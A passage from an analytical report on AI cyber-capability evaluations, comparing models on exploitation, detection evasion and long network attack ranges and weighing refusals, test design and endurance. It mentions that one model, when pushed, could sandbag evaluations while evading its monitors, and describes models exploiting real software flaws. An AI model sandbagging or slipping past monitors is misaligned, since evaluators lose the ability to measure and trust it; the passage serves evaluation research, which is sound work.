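| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| FrontierCyber, all tiers | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra's FrontierCyber successes include working attacks on real products. It found a memory error in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code with the server's privileges. The flaw was still present in the latest release. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app that was only allowed to read text messages to change or delete them. It did this by reverse engineering parts of the phone's software, and it tested the attack on its own data before touching the target message.

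Astra's evasion average is hard to interpret because Irregular doesn't publish how many of the 22 Atomic Challenges test evasion. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once and never failed in the other two areas, so both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. The suite must have at least five evasion tasks, because with only four, two complete failures would cap the average at 50%. If there are exactly five, Astra averaged about 87% on the three it solved, which would mean it has nearly mastered evasion except for two very hard tasks. If there are ten, it averaged 65% on the eight it solved, which would mean it is unreliable at most of them.

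### Could refusals explain the evasion score?

Irregular doesn't say whether filters were on, how often either model refused, or how it scored refusals. Astra's 100% score on exploitation suggests that it had looser safeguards than the public product, which refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI also described Irregular's earlier capture-the-flag tests as using "reduced-safeguard configurations".

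Refusals could still have affected evasion more than exploitation, since rewriting malware to get past antivirus software sounds more harmful than exploiting a bug in a test program. Without a refusal count, Astra's evasion ability could be anywhere from 52% to 100%.

Refusals could keep the score flat if Astra became more skilled but also refused more often. For example, if its true ability had risen to 75%, it would have had to refuse 31% of its attempts to score 52%. OpenAI did put more work into Astra's refusals than into Sol's, but it would be quite a coincidence for the extra refusals to cancel out the extra skill so neatly. A more likely way to get a flat score is for both models to always refuse the same few tasks, which would cap their scores at the same level. The two tasks that Astra never solved could be among them.

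There is some indirect evidence against reluctance as the explanation for Astra's evasion score. Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to permit more security work, broadly comparable to Astra except on long multistep tasks. If learned caution had halved Astra's evasion score, GPT-6 Cyber should have been clearly better at evasion. However, broadly comparable results could still hide a difference on a handful of tasks.

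Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag in evaluations without being caught, so clean transcripts wouldn't be enough evidence. But sandbagging seems unlikely here, because Astra would have had to hold back on evasion alone, while scoring 100% in the other two areas, and still finish one point from Sol.

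### Other explanations for flat evasion scores

A weak test setup is a more plausible explanation. An agent writing an exploit quickly learns whether it worked, because the flag appears or the program crashes, but an agent trying to stay hidden may get no signal until it has been caught. Human attackers solve this by practicing against a copy of the security product on their own machine. If Irregular's agents had no copy of the detection software, they had to guess what would set it off. Irregular doesn't say what tools the agents had, so the evasion score could be low for this reason, which doesn't affect the other two areas.

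Retries and extra commands improve scores on other tests by helping a model find exploits, but they may be useless or harmful on tests of evasion, because each one is another chance to trigger an alarm. If every command has a 1% chance of being noticed, an attacker who runs 30 commands gets caught 26% of the time, and one who runs 100 gets caught 63% of the time.

Models may also lack knowledge of how to evade detection. Security companies keep many of their detection rules secret and change them often, so a published trick may stop working before a model learns it. Models may get little practice at evasion as well. Google DeepMind's researchers found in 2025 that evaluators had neglected it, and AISI acknowledged in July 2026 that agents in its cyber ranges face no penalty for setting off alerts. If developers train models on similar tasks, a successful attack earns the same reward whether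 or not it sets off alerts.

Two unsolved tasks are not enough to tell whether they are simply very hard or the model lacks some specific knowledge.

On this evidence, missing knowledge and a lack of feedback seem the most likely causes, with refusals a real possibility on some tasks. Irregular could narrow this down with little effort by publishing refusal counts for each area. It could also rerun the evasion tasks and give the agent a copy of the detection software. If Astra's score jumped, the setup was the cause. If it stayed near 52% and the transcripts showed real attempts, the model probably doesn't know how to evade detection.

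### Hardened targets

A hardened target is one whose owner has removed easy ways in and added defences against the rest. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw in Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This conclusion appears to rest largely on the Elite tier, which has only seven challenges, according to Socket.

Zero out of seven is weak evidence. If Astra had the same 39% chance on an Elite task as on a Hard one, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time, so the Elite tasks probably are harder for it. At its 17% rate on Hard tasks, Sol would fail all seven about 27% of the time, so its zero is very little evidence that the Elite tasks are harder for it. The tiers are also only predictions of difficulty. Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and Sol scored about the same on all three lower tiers.

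Nobody may know whether the Elite tasks can be solved at all. Unlike a capture-the-flag puzzle, they have no planted solution, so an unsolved challenge might contain a vulnerability that Astra missed, or no usable vulnerability. Finding a bug isn't enough either. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* lists several ways in which a real vulnerability can fail to produce an attack:

- The vulnerable code may not run in the way the product is set up.
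- The attacker's input may never reach it.
- The bug may not combine with others into a path to anything valuable.

These obstacles help explain how a model can score 100% on short exploitation tasks and still fail on 140 of 226 real targets.

Refusals are a poor explanation for the Elite result. The models in earlier studies refused based on how a request sounded, and requests for Elite tasks presumably sound much like those for Hard tasks, which Astra solved fairly often. A limited budget is a more likely explanation. Irregular reports that Astra's successful runs would have been much cheaper than Sol's at the same price per token, so a fixed budget would have cut off Sol more often. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from efficiency. Irregular doesn't give the budget or say whether either model was still improving at the limit.

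OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which doesn't necessarily contradict Irregular's findings. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can earn that rating either by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by devising and carrying out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when told only the desired goal. A model could do the second without breaking into any of Irregular's seven Elite targets.

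OpenAI also drew on assessments led by experts, and Socket warns against confusing those internal successes with Irregular's results. Experts may pick more promising targets or set up a run better than an automated suite does. Some of the difference could also come from different meanings of "hardened", which can describe a well-run office network or the latest version of a phone.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

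AISI's ranges test complete attacks on networks. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, Constantin reports, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

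| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first test (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first test | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
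| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early, so it doesn't count as a failure.

Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview has two sets of results because Anthropic had an early internal version and a much stronger one that it gave to its partners. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The gap between the two versions, three completions against six, is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good models with ten runs each could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is stronger evidence that it was better.

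In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first version of the model completed 22 of 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have stopped after about 18 on average. The model was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of those seven runs might have finished with a larger budget.

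Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per solve on Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI tested all three models on Zero Energy with cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9 interprets this as covering safety training as well as filters, but AISI doesn't specify, so leftover caution could have contributed to Sol's failures. However, Sol had readily carried out attacks in AISI's July ranges, and AISI gives a different explanation, noting that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's score of zero in this one setup may therefore not be its limit.

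The ranges don't measure evasion, the skill on which Astra was weakest. Only automated controls guarded Zero Energy, so a model could attack conspicuously as long as those controls didn't stop it. A perfect score on Zero Energy therefore doesn't conflict with a 52% score on evasion. In April AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of an attack) and real-time incident response.

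A setup error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach more internal systems at the start. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

### Why a stalled run is hard to interpret

A model that stops at step 18 of 32 may lack the skill for step 19. It may also have lost track of a password it found at step 6, used up its budget on a dead end, or stopped working toward the goal. Its score on the cyber range is the same in all of these cases. AISI could not determine which explanation applied when the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones.

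Mythos Preview couldn't finish the attack on an industrial control system in the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI warned that the result doesn't necessarily show weakness on industrial systems.

Small errors also add up over a long attack. If a model had the same chance of success at every step of The Last Ones, and each step depended on the one before, it would need 96.3% reliability per step to finish 30% of its runs and 98.4% to finish 60%. A test of single steps with ten attempts each could hardly detect that difference, even though it doubles the number of completed attacks. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains that real operations require chaining many different tasks together, which is why Irregular has added scenario tests to its single-task ones.

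Testers could separate hacking skill from endurance by saving the network's state just before the point where runs stall, then starting a fresh agent there with the passwords and notes from earlier steps. Suppose a model gets past step 19 in only 2 of 10 long runs that reach it. If fresh agents succeed 9 times out of 10, the model has the skill but loses it during long runs. If they also succeed only twice, the model probably lacks the skill, or the tools for that step are inadequate.

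This comparison can mislead because the tester chooses which notes to hand over, and working out which of a thousand details matters is part of the skill. The saved state also has to come from a real run, not a clean copy, because the agent may have damaged the network during the long run, for instance by locking an account. Testers could also check endurance by giving the same model an equally long routine administration task on the same network. If the model loses track there too, it has a general problem with long tasks, which would also lower its software engineering scores and shouldn't count as a lag in a hacking subskill.

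Endurance looks like less of a problem for the newest models than it did in the spring. GPT-6 Astra's median solve on Zero Energy took nearly two days, and it succeeded in every run that finished. Yet it succeeded in only 59% of its attempts on CyScenarioBench, even though it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. The scenarios may need skills that Zero Energy doesn't test, such as evasion. Time limits could also have lowered the success rate. Irregular usually has two or three days with a new model, which is too short for many 43-hour attempts, though the company doesn't say how long its scenario runs could last.

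Thesis9 reports that AISI will test two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Comparing them will show whether models are worse at breaking in or at moving around once inside. It won't isolate endurance, because both tests end in a long attack.
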